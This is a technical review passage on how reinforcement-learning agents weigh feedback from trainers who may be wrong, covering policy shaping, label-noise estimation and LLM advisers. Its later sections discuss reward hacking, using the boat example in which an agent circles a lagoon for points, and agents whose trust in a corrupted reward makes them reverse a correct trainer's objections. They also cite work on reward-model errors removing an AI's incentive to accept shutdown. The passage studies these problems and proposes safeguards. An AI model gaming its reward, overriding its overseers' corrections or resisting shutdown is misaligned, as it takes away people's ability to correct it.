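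- Consistency is based on the last ten recommendations in the state. An action that the trainer named all ten times scores 1, eight times scores 0.6, and five times or fewer scores 0.
- Retrospective optimality is x from REPaIR, applied to recommended actions.
- Behavioural cues are signs of hesitation, such as a slow response or certain facial movements.

The word "consistency" has a different meaning here from C. A trainer who always recommends the same wrong action scores 1.

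Scherf and colleagues tried this on a 4 × 5 grid with a goal and some fires, where the simulated advice was correct in every state but one. When the bad advice in that state varied, LUNAA learned faster than an agent that received no advice, even without the behavioural cues. It also beat a baseline that increased its reliance on its own policy at the same rate in every state during training. When the bad advice was always the same, LUNAA without cues did no better than the baseline (p = 0.605), and both learned more slowly than the agent that received no advice.

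Retrospective optimality should have caught the repeated mistake, and the paper doesn't explain why it didn't. One possible reason is that a detour on the way to a 100-point goal lowers the return by only a few points, as in the bin task. Another is that the published algorithm stores the episode's return under the recommended action even if the agent rejected the recommendation. The algorithm can then credit bad advice for an episode that went well because the agent ignored it.

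Adding simulated signs of hesitation solved the problem, as long as they were accurate. If the trainer seemed confident about half of the bad advice, the agent learned more slowly than it would have alone.

An experiment with 28 people shows that advisers can be confidently wrong. Participants advised a robot arm on sorting objects into boxes. In one task, the objects and boxes had matching colours, but the correct box depended on weight, which the participants couldn't see. They gave more wrong advice about boxes than about other steps, such as when to grasp. Yet when nobody told them the results, they answered the questions about boxes slightly faster than the others (1.60 seconds compared with 1.81). In another task, where they knew that weight mattered, they took 2.56 seconds over unfamiliar objects and 1.17 over familiar ones. Response times therefore revealed doubt, but not confidently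 held false beliefs. Facial movements didn't clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

In the colour task, LUNAA still learned faster from the advice than the baseline did, without using the cues. The consistency score probably helped. The robot's states recorded an object's weight but not its colour, so people with a fixed false belief that they should sort by colour looked indecisive, because they recommended different boxes in what was, for the robot, the same state.

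The final report on the project behind LUNAA, by Koert, Kempf and colleagues (2025), describes an extended version that estimates the agent's confidence in its own policy separately for each state. In the original, this confidence depends only on how many episodes the agent has played. The team compared five ways of estimating confidence by state. The extended version learned faster than the original in simulation, and an experiment with 26 people supported using human uncertainty as a warning sign. The project also produced a system that recognises uncertainty from video, sound and response times about as well as people do.

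### Evidence, cost and the errors each method catches

The methods differ in how much they have to store and in how finely they can divide a trainer's good advice from the bad.

| Method | Evidence from experience | What the agent has to keep | Where trust can differ | Trainer who is usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPaIR | Best return after the action | One return per labelled state-action pair | Each state-action pair | Agent can reverse labels |
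| Consensus check | Network's preferred action | One number | Nowhere | Agent listens less |
| Sridharan's weight | Several policies trained on reward | Those policies and one learned from feedback | Nowhere | Agent listens less |
| LUNAA | Best return after the advice | Returns and up to ten recommendations per state | Each state and action | Agent rejects advice |

Suppose a trainer is always wrong in one tenth of the states and always right in the rest. The average C is 0.9, and even if Erskine and colleagues' method estimated it perfectly, the agent would give as much weight to the labels in that tenth as to all the others. The consensus check and Sridharan's weight would also rate this trainer highly in every state. Only REPaIR and LUNAA could reject the wrong labels and keep the right ones, provided that the bad actions led to clearly lower returns.

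REPaIR also works well when a trainer's accuracy changes. It compares each label with the action's returns and doesn't use the trainer's record, so a novice's early mistakes don't count against the labels they give after becoming an expert.

But ignoring a trainer's record in other states wastes information. If a trainer has been wrong in 50 states, an agent that estimates C will rely less on the trainer's label in the fifty-first, while REPaIR starts afresh there and can't check the label until an episode that includes the action has ended. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues suggest that robots could learn which states resemble each other and apply a pattern of mistakes to new ones. A simpler combination would start with an estimated C in every state and adjust it where local returns conflict with it, though none of these studies tried this.

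All four methods rely on experience that comes from reward, and Kessler Faulkner and colleagues state that REPaIR needs the reward to be correct. Sridharan's more cautious agent alternately treats the reward-trained policies and the human feedback as the truth and uses each to set the weight of the other, so it has to store several policies. In *Learning to Trust*, the agent treats the adviser's reliability as another hidden fact about the world and can ask for a suggestion, at a penalty, when the information seems worth it.

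## Does the effect change when a neural network replaces label counts?

Yes, and the effect of an overestimate can reverse. An assumed consistency Ĉ that is too high makes the agent too sure about each action when it uses label counts, but can make it less sure when it uses a neural network trained on the same labels, as long as the network averages over many labels. If the network memorises the labels individually, the value of Ĉ hardly affects the result, and every mistaken label has its full effect.

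### Why counts fail in large state spaces

With Advise's counts, a label has no influence until the agent returns to exactly the same state. This happens often on a 5 × 5 grid, but almost never when the state includes continuous quantities such as a robot's joint angle.

Dividing the quantities into intervals doesn't help much. Six numbers describe a two-jointed arm reaching for a target: two angles, two speeds and the target's two coordinates. Dividing each into ten intervals gives a million cells, or five million counts if there are five actions. A thousand labels would reach at most 0.02% of those counts.

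In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the label counts with a neural network. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, takes the state as input and estimates, for each action, the probability y that the action is optimal. A label in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. As in Advise, the agent multiplies these estimates by its experience policy, which here comes from a deep Q-network. Several actions can have a high y at once, as under the separate formula.

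### A loss that contains C

Let h be 1 for a "right" label and 0 for a "wrong" one. The probability of a label, given the network's output, is

P(h | y) = y · C^h · (1−C)^(1−h) + (1−y) · C^(1−h) · (1−C)^h

The probability of a "right" label is yC + (1−y)(1−C), where the first term covers an optimal action labeled correctly and the second a suboptimal action labeled by mistake. Training minimizes a loss equal to the negative logarithm of this probability. At C = 1 the loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, and at C = 0 it is cross-entropy with every label reversed. At C = 0.5 the loss is the same whatever the network outputs, so the network learns nothing from the labels.

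### What a wrong value does to the output

Wei and colleagues don't work out what happens when Ĉ differs from C. The derivation below starts from their likelihood but isn't in their papers, and no experiment has tested it.

Suppose an action draws "right" labels at rate r, over many labels in states that the network treats alike. With m = yĈ + (1−y)(1−Ĉ), the average loss per label is

−r · ln m − (1−r) · ln(1−m)

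This is smallest when m = r. Solving for y gives the network's best output:

y = (r − (1−Ĉ)) / (2Ĉ − 1), clipped to the range 0 to 1

For an optimal action and a trainer with C = 0.8, r is 0.8. The network's best output is 0.6/0.6 = 1 at Ĉ = 0.8 and 0.75/0.9 ≈ 0.83 at Ĉ = 0.95. For a suboptimal action, the best outputs are 0 and 0.17, respectively. The table compares the network with the separate formula for counts, using the same labels.

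| Ĉ | Counts, four "right" and one "wrong" | Network, 80% "right" | Counts, one "right" | Network, one memorised "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.9999 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.999999 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1 |

The difference comes from what y measures. Under the count formula, an action is either optimal or not, so each further label multiplies the odds. The network's loss is computed as if the action's optimality were redrawn for each label with probability y, which makes y a proportion rather than a degree of belief. At Ĉ = 0.95, only 5% of the labels on an optimal action should be wrong. This trainer gets 20% wrong, and the network can fit the excess only by lowering y, as though the action were sometimes suboptimal.

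Wei and colleagues note that their likelihood matches the original policy shaping in the discrete case. This holds if y can only be 0 or 1 and Bayes' rule assigns a probability to each value. Training a network instead searches for the single y that fits best.

The softer output makes the agent act randomly more often. If five actions look equally good from experience and one is optimal, the agent takes the optimal one every time at Ĉ = 0.8, 56% of the time at 0.95, and 50% of the time at 1. The 2013 advice to choose the closest overestimate worked for label counts because it reduced random actions, but with a neural network it would increase them.

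If the trainer's mistakes are random, an underestimate Ĉ that stays above one half still gives the correct outputs, 1 for good moves and 0 for bad ones. But if the trainer misjudges one part of the task, the underestimate can rule out a good move there. For a good move labeled "right" only 40% of the time, the output is 0.33 at Ĉ = 0.8 but 0 at Ĉ = 0.55.

### When each state has only one label

All of this depends on the network pooling labels from similar states. In a continuous space, most states have a single label, so the rate r for each of those states is either 0 or 1. A network flexible enough to fit each state separately will output 1 after a "right" and 0 after a "wrong", for any Ĉ above one half. When C is 0.8, one in five of those outputs is completely wrong. The 2021 method's estimates for single state-action pairs became extreme for the same reason.

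Ĉ still affects how quickly the network learns. When y is 0.5, one training step on a label changes the output's log-odds in proportion to 2Ĉ − 1, so the change is 1.5 times as large at Ĉ = 0.95 as at 0.8. An overestimate therefore strengthens labels early in training, much as it does with counts. The gap widens for labels that contradict what the network has learned from neighbouring states. If y is 0.05 and a "right" label arrives, the change is 3.6 times as large at 0.95 as at 0.8. Overestimating C therefore makes the network memorise these contradictory labels sooner, and they are often mistakes.

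The same problem arises in image classification. Forward correction adds the expected noise to a model's predictions before comparing them with noisy labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) found that the method's success depends heavily on the accuracy of the noise estimate. Toner (2023), in *Label Noise*, points out that even forward correction with the true noise rates, which leads to the right answer given unlimited data, doesn't stop a network from overfitting a finite set of noisy labels.

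### Fading the labels out

Wei and colleagues expected some overfitting and added a clamp that restricts each output to the range from 0.5 − β to 0.5 + β, where β = 0.5 · α^t shrinks with the number of time steps t. In their tests α lay between 0.99997 and 0.999997. With α = 0.99997, the outputs can range only from 0.13 to 0.87 after 10,000 steps, so the labels can favour one action over another by a factor of at most 6.7. After 100,000 steps that maximum falls to 1.1.

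The clamp also hides errors in Ĉ. Once β falls below one third, outputs of 1 and 0.83 are clamped to the same value, so for well-averaged labels at C = 0.8 it no longer matters whether Ĉ is 0.8 or 0.95. β reaches one third after about 13,500 steps at the fastest rate and 135,000 at the slowest. But the clamp reduces the influence of good labels as quickly as that of bad ones, because α doesn't depend on the trainer.

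### The Reacher experiments

The test task was Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent could turn either joint in either direction or do nothing, and earned 1 point for each step in which the arm's tip was within 0.015 of the target. A simulated trainer labelled every tenth action for the first 10,000 steps, about 1,000 labels in all. An action was labelled "right" if its Q-value was within 2.5% of the best, and the researchers then flipped 0%, 25% or 40% of the labels at random.

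They compared Deep Policy Shaping with a deep Q-network that had no trainer, and with DQN-TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback and has no setting for the trainer's accuracy. Because a real trainer wouldn't have the patience for repeated tuning, the main comparison averaged results over 100 random choices of the learning rate and other settings. A second comparison used the best result from ten such choices. The table gives each method's total reward during learning relative to the network without a trainer.

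| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping, 100 random settings | DQN-TAMER, 100 random settings | Deep Policy Shaping, best of ten | DQN-TAMER, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% | +35% | +25% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% | +15% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% | +6% | +11% |

Across the random settings, Deep Policy Shaping improved results significantly only when the labels were perfect. With 60% of labels correct, it did no measurable harm, whereas DQN-TAMER did significantly worse than the network without a trainer. The best-of-ten figures overstate the benefit of both methods because the network without a trainer was not tuned with a similar search.

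Ĉ equalled the true share of correct labels in every experiment, so the results can't show whether an overestimate softens the outputs or speeds up memorising. A short version of the paper, *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (2021), leaves mismatched values to future work.

Even with the correct value of Ĉ, estimates of y are noisy when the trainer is poor. At Ĉ = 0.6, the formula for y divides by 0.2, which multiplies random errors in r by five. With twenty labels on similar states, r is uncertain by about 0.11, so y is uncertain by about 0.55, more than half its range.

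### Estimating the share of wrong labels

In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) use the noise level to filter labels instead of putting it in the loss. Their agent receives no reward, so a few labels known to be correct establish the direction of the feedback, which other methods establish from experience. A classifier first learns from these labels, then predicts the labels in each training batch and ranks the given labels by how badly they fit its predictions. With 256 labels and 30% noise, the program keeps the 179 that fit best, reverses the 46 that fit worst and discards the other 31.

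In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, this raised the share of correct labels from 70% to about 95% in one version that started from 25 clean examples. The full method learned well with 30% noise and 1,000 labels but became unstable at 40% noise. When the starting examples were noisy too, it still worked with 10% or 20% noise but began to fail at 30%.

The program needs the noise level in advance. If the ranking were perfect and the true noise were 30%, setting the level to 10% would leave about a fifth of the training labels wrong, while setting it to 40% would leave none wrong and discard only ten correct labels in every hundred. So for this filter, overestimating the noise does less harm than underestimating it.

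Li (2024), in *CANOR COACH*, a related thesis from the University of Alberta, tries to estimate the noise from the labels themselves. The procedure groups nearby states and counts conflicts, such as the same action getting both "right" and "wrong", or two different actions both getting "right". It treats the labels with the most conflicts as noise. Restated as estimates of C, the results in Cart Pole were:

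| True C | Estimate from 500 labels | Estimate from 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

With 500 labels, the procedure overestimates every trainer's consistency, especially that of the least consistent trainers. In Deep Policy Shaping, using an estimate of 0.72 when the true consistency is 0.6 would lower the output that minimizes the loss for an optimal action from 1 to 0.73. The estimates from 5,000 labels are much better, but the learning experiments in Cart Pole allowed only 1,000. Those experiments also used the true noise level, so it isn't known how well an agent would learn with the estimates. Because conflicts in a two-action task look the same at C and 1 − C, Li has to assume that most labels are correct.

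When the trainer is a program, researchers can measure its errors directly. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents to operate desktop software, with a vision-language model judging from the final screenshot whether the task was done. They measured the judge's error rates on separate tasks with known outcomes, then replaced each verdict of 1 or 0 with

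(verdict − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

If both error rates are 1 − Ĉ, this is the formula for y without the clipping. The corrected reward raised success rates by an average of 5.1 percentage points compared with the raw verdicts. Within one operating system, though, the correction only shifts and rescales the reward, so apart from discounting, both versions have the same best policy. The gain probably comes from how the size and sign of rewards affect the learning algorithm. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often rewards are flipped, then applies a similar correction when training language models.

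Another option is to train without estimating how often labels are wrong. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the share of corrupted labels was hard to estimate, and instead uses mean absolute error, a loss that tolerates noise. For yes-or-no labels, Deep Policy Shaping's loss approaches mean absolute error, apart from its scale, as Ĉ falls towards one half. The best output then follows the majority label, which works at any noise level below 50%.

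### A confidence for each label

Mathematically, the labels don't all have to share one C. If each label has its own probability c of being correct, both Advise's label weight and the network's loss can use c in place of C. One "right" label with c = 0.95 then outweighs seven "wrong" labels with c = 0.6. Reliable values of c are hard to find, however.

Recent work on language models estimates label reliability from the labelling program itself. *SCAN* (2025) trains a model to judge steps of reasoning, softens the labels on steps shortly before an error, and adjusts labels by the labelling model's confidence in the question. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), a step is labelled right if any sampled continuation reaches the correct answer. A step that succeeds once in sixteen tries therefore gets the same label as one that succeeds fifteen times, so the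 paper uses the success rate to judge how reliable the label is. *AQA-TTRL* (2025) has no correct answers to compare with, so it measures how many of a model's own answers agree. It limits the resulting weights to between 1 and 2.7 in case this confidence is misplaced, which is sensible because a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample.

Language models have also taken the trainer's place in policy shaping. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, had a small language model recommend actions in a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model answers several times with random parts of its network switched off, and the program averages the answers. The entropy H of the average, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means no preference, sets the balance:

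P = (1 − H) · P(model) + H · P(agent)

This earned 45% more reward over training than fading the advice out on a fixed schedule. Averaging several answers instead of using one added only 2%, in single runs with the same random seed. When the advice was wrong, H exceeded 0.5 in 80% of cases, so the other 20% of wrong recommendations came with fairly high confidence.

*Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) refined the approach. Its agent reached the goal in 99.9% of episodes on a 4 × 4 grid, compared with 94% without the repeated answers. On an 8 × 8 grid, it succeeded in 99.7% of episodes with them and 72.3% without. But the model already chose the same action as a perfect planner in 99% of states, so there was little bad advice to detect. The experiments also used only one random seed, and one of the nine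 settings for the repeated answers failed completely, while the other eight took about seven steps.

With the mixing formula, unlike with Advise, the agent's experience can't outweigh confident advice. Suppose the model gives 97% probability to a wrong action and splits the rest evenly among four others. H is then 0.11, and the agent takes the wrong action at least 86% of the time, even after it has learned from reward which action is right. If the agent multiplied the two policies instead, and its experience gave the right action 99.9% probability and split the rest evenly, it would take the right action 97% of the time.

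## What if the agent's reward is wrong instead of the trainer?

Methods that check labels against experience assume that the reward shows which actions are best. Sridharan's agent is a partial exception because it sometimes treats the human feedback as the truth instead. If the reward is wrong, the agent can mistake a reliable trainer for an unreliable one and reverse the trainer's labels, so that each correct objection makes the agent more likely to repeat its mistake.

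*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and got a high score while losing every race. A trainer who wanted the boat to win would call each turn into the lagoon "wrong", but it was the best move according to the agent's reward.

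### One disagreement, two explanations

Suppose the trainer judges every move correctly by the standard of winning the race, so C = 1. The agent's reward-based judgement meets that standard only 30% of the time, so q = 0.3. The agreement rate is then

A = qC + (1−q)(1−C) = 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0 = 0.3

A perfect reward with a trainer who is right 30% of the time gives the same A as a perfect trainer with a reward that is right 30% of the time, because the formula doesn't change when C and q are swapped. More labels make the estimate of A more precise, but they can't distinguish the two cases.

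Repeated labels don't settle whether the trainer or the agent is wrong either. If the trainer always gives the same label to the same move, and judges it independently each time, C must be 1 or 0. An agreement rate of 0.3 then means that q is 0.3 if C is 1, or 0.7 if C is 0. The usual assumption that the agent judges better than chance selects q = 0.7, and so wrongly implies that the trainer is always wrong when the trainer is in fact always right.

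*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result for programs that infer people's goals from their behaviour. Any explanation that combines a goal with a way of planning has a counterpart with the opposite goal and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it has. Both predict the same behaviour and are about equally complex, so a preference for simple explanations can't decide between them. The program needs an assumption that it can't get from observing behaviour. An agent that trusts its reward over its trainer makes an assumption of this kind.

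Advise defines a correct label as one that agrees with the optimal policy, and the agent's reward determines which policy is optimal. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues define correct feedback in the same way. Under this definition, a trainer who objects to something the reward encourages is wrong, so an estimate of 0.3 isn't a mistake. The estimate becomes misleading when the designers wanted something other than what they rewarded.

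### How an objection becomes approval

Suppose the agent can enter the lagoon or stay on course, and its experience policy gives the lagoon a 90% probability. The trainer calls the lagoon "wrong" three times. With Ĉ = 0.3, each objection multiplies the lagoon's odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and its probability rises to 99% after all three. With Ĉ fixed at 0.8, each objection divides the odds by 4, and the probability falls to 12%.

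The table compares four ways to respond to an agreement rate of 0.3. The middle column covers the case where the trainer is perfect and the reward is wrong. The last column covers the case where the reward is right and the trainer's true C is 0.3, and shows how far one label shifts the log-odds towards the correct conclusion on average. All the figures are calculated.

| Value of Ĉ | Perfect trainer: probability of the lagoon after three objections | Bad trainer: average gain per label |
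|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (reverse the labels) | 99% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 (ignore them) | 90% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 73% | −0.16 |
| 0.8 | 12% | −0.55 |

No value does well in both columns, and the agent sees the same agreement rate in both cases.

If Ĉ is fixed above one half, each correct objection makes the bad move less likely, but the reward stays wrong. The 90% in this example corresponds to a Q-value gap of only 3.3 points at τ = 1.5. If the gap grows to 300 points, the trainer needs 145 objections at Ĉ = 0.8 to make the two moves equally likely.

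Even a reward that is wrong in only one place can produce an agreement rate of 30%. Suppose the agent and the trainer disagree only about the lagoon. While the lagoon accounts for 5% of the labelled moves, A is 0.95 and each objection carries a lot of weight. But the agent goes where the reward is high, so the lagoon's share can grow. When it reaches half, the labels carry no weight, and at 70%, A is 0.3.

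How quickly this happens depends on the method. Yamagata and colleagues give more weight to estimates from states with large Q-values, so a lagoon full of points can soon dominate the average. Erskine and colleagues count labels from all states equally and never discard old ones. If their agent were certain of its own judgements and had agreed with the trainer on 1,000 labels elsewhere, the trainer would have to object 1,080 times before the estimate fell to 0.5. This slowness protects a good trainer here, though it is a drawback when a trainer gets worse. REPaIR lacks this protection because it evaluates each label by the returns that followed the action. If circling produces the highest returns, REPaIR reverses the trainer's objections, however reliable the trainer has been elsewhere.

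### What the researchers say about wrong rewards

Yamagata and colleagues suggest using low estimates of the trainer's consistency to warn the people in charge that there may be a problem with the trainer, the reward function, or the way the designers defined the states and actions. A manager could then instruct or replace the trainer, or revise the setup until the agent's behaviour matches the feedback. The researchers argue that this adds a layer of safety.

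But their algorithm reverses a trainer's labels as soon as Ĉ falls below 0.5, so correct objections can do harm before a manager has looked at the estimate. Their experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because the simulated trainers had learned from the same reward as the agent. The same is true of the grid games in the 2025 paper, even though Erskine and colleagues give the difficulty of specifying rewards that match human intent as one reason to learn from human preferences.

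Kessler Faulkner and colleagues are more explicit about why REPaIR needs a correct reward. They cite Everitt and colleagues for the claim that an agent can't recover from a bad reward signal without additional information.

### What the corrupted-reward theorem proves

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which the designers care about, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one, and its effect can differ from state to state. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than a policy that knows the environment, including the corruption.

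They prove that if the true reward and the corruption could be anything, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret any agent could suffer.

The proof pairs each environment with a second one in which the true rewards are reversed. On a scale from 0 to 1, a state with a true reward of r in the first environment has a true reward of 1 − r in the second. A different corruption function makes the observed rewards identical, so the agent can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both.

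Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in the first environment earns 90 points of true reward and the worst earns 10. An agent that earns G points there has a regret of 90 − G. In the mirror image, the same agent earns 100 − G and the best policy earns 90, so the agent's regret is G − 10. The two regrets add up to 80, so at least one is 40 or more, which is half the worst policy's regret.

The theorem assumes that every kind of corruption is possible, and its basic model has a reward but no trainer, so it doesn't prove that a wrong reward is always beyond repair. A second source of information doesn't help if it could also be wrong in any way, because the agent can't distinguish accurate reports from reports that are all wrong in a consistent way.

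Everitt and colleagues prove that, with limited corruption, an agent can learn the true reward if it can get a report on each state from a place the designers have made safe. It can also do so if the number of places reporting on each state is more than twice the number that can be corrupt. With at most three corrupt places, seven reports are enough, because at least four of them must be correct.

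These positive results apply to faults that depend on where the agent is, such as a broken sensor in one room. They don't cover a trainer who misunderstands the task everywhere. So Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' claim is sound for an agent that has only a reward. But a trainer whose accuracy has been independently checked could supply the additional information they mention.

### A floor on the estimate

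The simplest safeguard is to keep Ĉ at or above 0.5, so that the agent can ignore a trainer but never reverse the trainer's labels. If the trainer is wrong most of the time, the agent loses the information it could have gained by reversing them. In the earlier group of eight trainers, this floor would keep 71% of the average gain from correct weights, compared with 26% for a fixed value of 0.8.

With a floor at exactly 0.5, the agent also ignores a perfect trainer when the reward is wrong. With a floor at 0.55, repeated objections would count, and eleven would cancel the agent's 90% preference for the lagoon. But a trainer who is usually wrong would then mislead the agent slightly with every label.

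Nobody appears to have tested a floor in policy shaping with a wrong reward. The closest experiment is in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). Twelve participants pushed a robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. In two of the four tasks, they were correcting for something missing from the robot's model of what people might want, such as keeping the cup close to the table.

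The robot estimated how well its model could explain each push, using a confidence value that could approach zero but never become negative. When the model couldn't explain a push, the robot learned little from it. In the two tasks with a missing feature, this led to significantly lower regret than a fixed confidence (p = 0.001), and in the other two it made no significant difference. The robot still couldn't learn the missing preference, so it benefited only by avoiding false conclusions. The researchers told the participants which path to teach, so the study didn't measure the harm from ruling out negative confidence when the person is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a wrong set of possible goals from a wrong model of the person.

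### A strong prior or an initial period of trust

A strong prior only delays the reversal. If the agent is certain of its own judgements and the agreement rate is 0.3, making the 2025 method's prior ten times as strong delays the reversal from 200 labels to 2,000. The delay is the same whether the trainer or the reward is at fault, so a prior that protects a good trainer for longer also lets a bad one mislead the agent for longer. The 2025 experiments included both reliable and unreliable trainers but no deliberately wrong reward, so they don't show how well the prior would protect a good trainer when the reward is wrong.

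*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tests a safeguard that also looks for signs of a faulty model. A simulated robot infers what a person values from the person's orders. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks whether each one would be the best choice under any preferences it can represent. If too many orders fail the check, the robot treats its model as incomplete and keeps obeying.

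This robot earned more than one without the check when its model was missing features, and did equally well when no features were missing. But a robot that keeps obeying loses the most when the person is often wrong. Milli and colleagues prove that, when the model is correct, a robot that infers what the person wants eventually outperforms an obedient one, and by more when the person's orders are worse.

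The check works because a robot with a sound model should almost always agree with the first order it receives. In policy shaping, however, an untrained agent often disagrees with a perfect trainer even when the reward is correct, so early disagreement is not a sign that the reward is wrong.

### Trusted check questions

The designers could test the trainer and the agent's reward-based judgement separately on moves whose correct labels they know. In the boat example, a perfect trainer would get all ten questions right, while the agent would get about three right. If the trainer were at fault, the scores would be reversed. A trainer with C = 0.3 has about a 5% chance of getting more than half of ten questions right.

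When the trainer really is usually wrong, the only drawbacks of check questions are that the agent gives up a few useful labels and someone has to write the questions. The agent can then reverse the trainer's labels with good reason. The answers must not come from the reward, or they will repeat its errors. The questions also have to cover the disputed behaviour, because questions about steering on the open course won't reveal that the reward is wrong about the lagoon.

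The theorem about safe places gives this idea some support. CANDERE-COACH also used a few labels known to be correct, but its agent had no reward. Only reasoning supports the use of check questions for a policy-shaping agent with a wrong reward.

### Asking a person before reversing labels

Yamagata and colleagues suggest a review by a manager, which the agent could require before reversing labels. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent would set the label weight to zero and show the manager the moves where the trainer's labels conflict with the reward. A manager who saw the boat circling would probably spot the problem at once, but one who saw only an estimate of 0.3 could easily replace a good trainer.

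If the trainer is usually wrong, the agent gets no benefit from reversing the labels until someone replies, and the full benefit after that. The program can also raise false alarms, because even a good trainer's agreement rate can fall below one half by chance early in training. It should therefore wait for more evidence before it asks. Nobody appears to have tested this safeguard in policy shaping either.

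The request should also not depend on the agent's own estimate of whether asking is worthwhile. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in a system's model of the reward can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands, because it follows them only if it expects them to be informative. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. A fixed rule that blocks any reversal without approval would be such a module.

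### Doubting or correcting the reward

All four safeguards adjust how the agent treats the trainer and leave its trust in the reward unchanged. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, recommend doubting both. When two confident sources conflict, at least one must be wrong, and multiplying their probabilities can give meaningless results because every hypothesis is very unlikely according to one source or the other. They propose spreading belief over a wider range of possible rewards, so that the agent keeps its options open and asks for more information. They tested this in a toy environment. The drawback is that the agent becomes more cautious, so it would hesitate to follow a correct reward when the trainer is usually wrong.

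An agent can also rely less on its reward without a trainer. Everitt and colleagues tested an agent that picks at random from the states with the highest observed rewards instead of always seeking the top one. In a small grid, ordinary Q-learning spent almost all its time on a tile with a falsely high reward, while the randomising agent often settled on a tile with a real one. This method has no trainer who could mislead it, but it gives up some reward when the reward function is correct.

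*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty, 2025) describes a way for people to correct the reward itself. The method keeps the designers' reward and learns an adjustment to it from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Correcting the reward for a few steps can be enough, and on a set of reward-hacking tests the method needed far fewer choices than learning a reward from scratch. However, it relies on those people being right. A trainer who is usually wrong could turn a good reward into a bad one, and the agent would then have no sound experience left to judge the trainer by.
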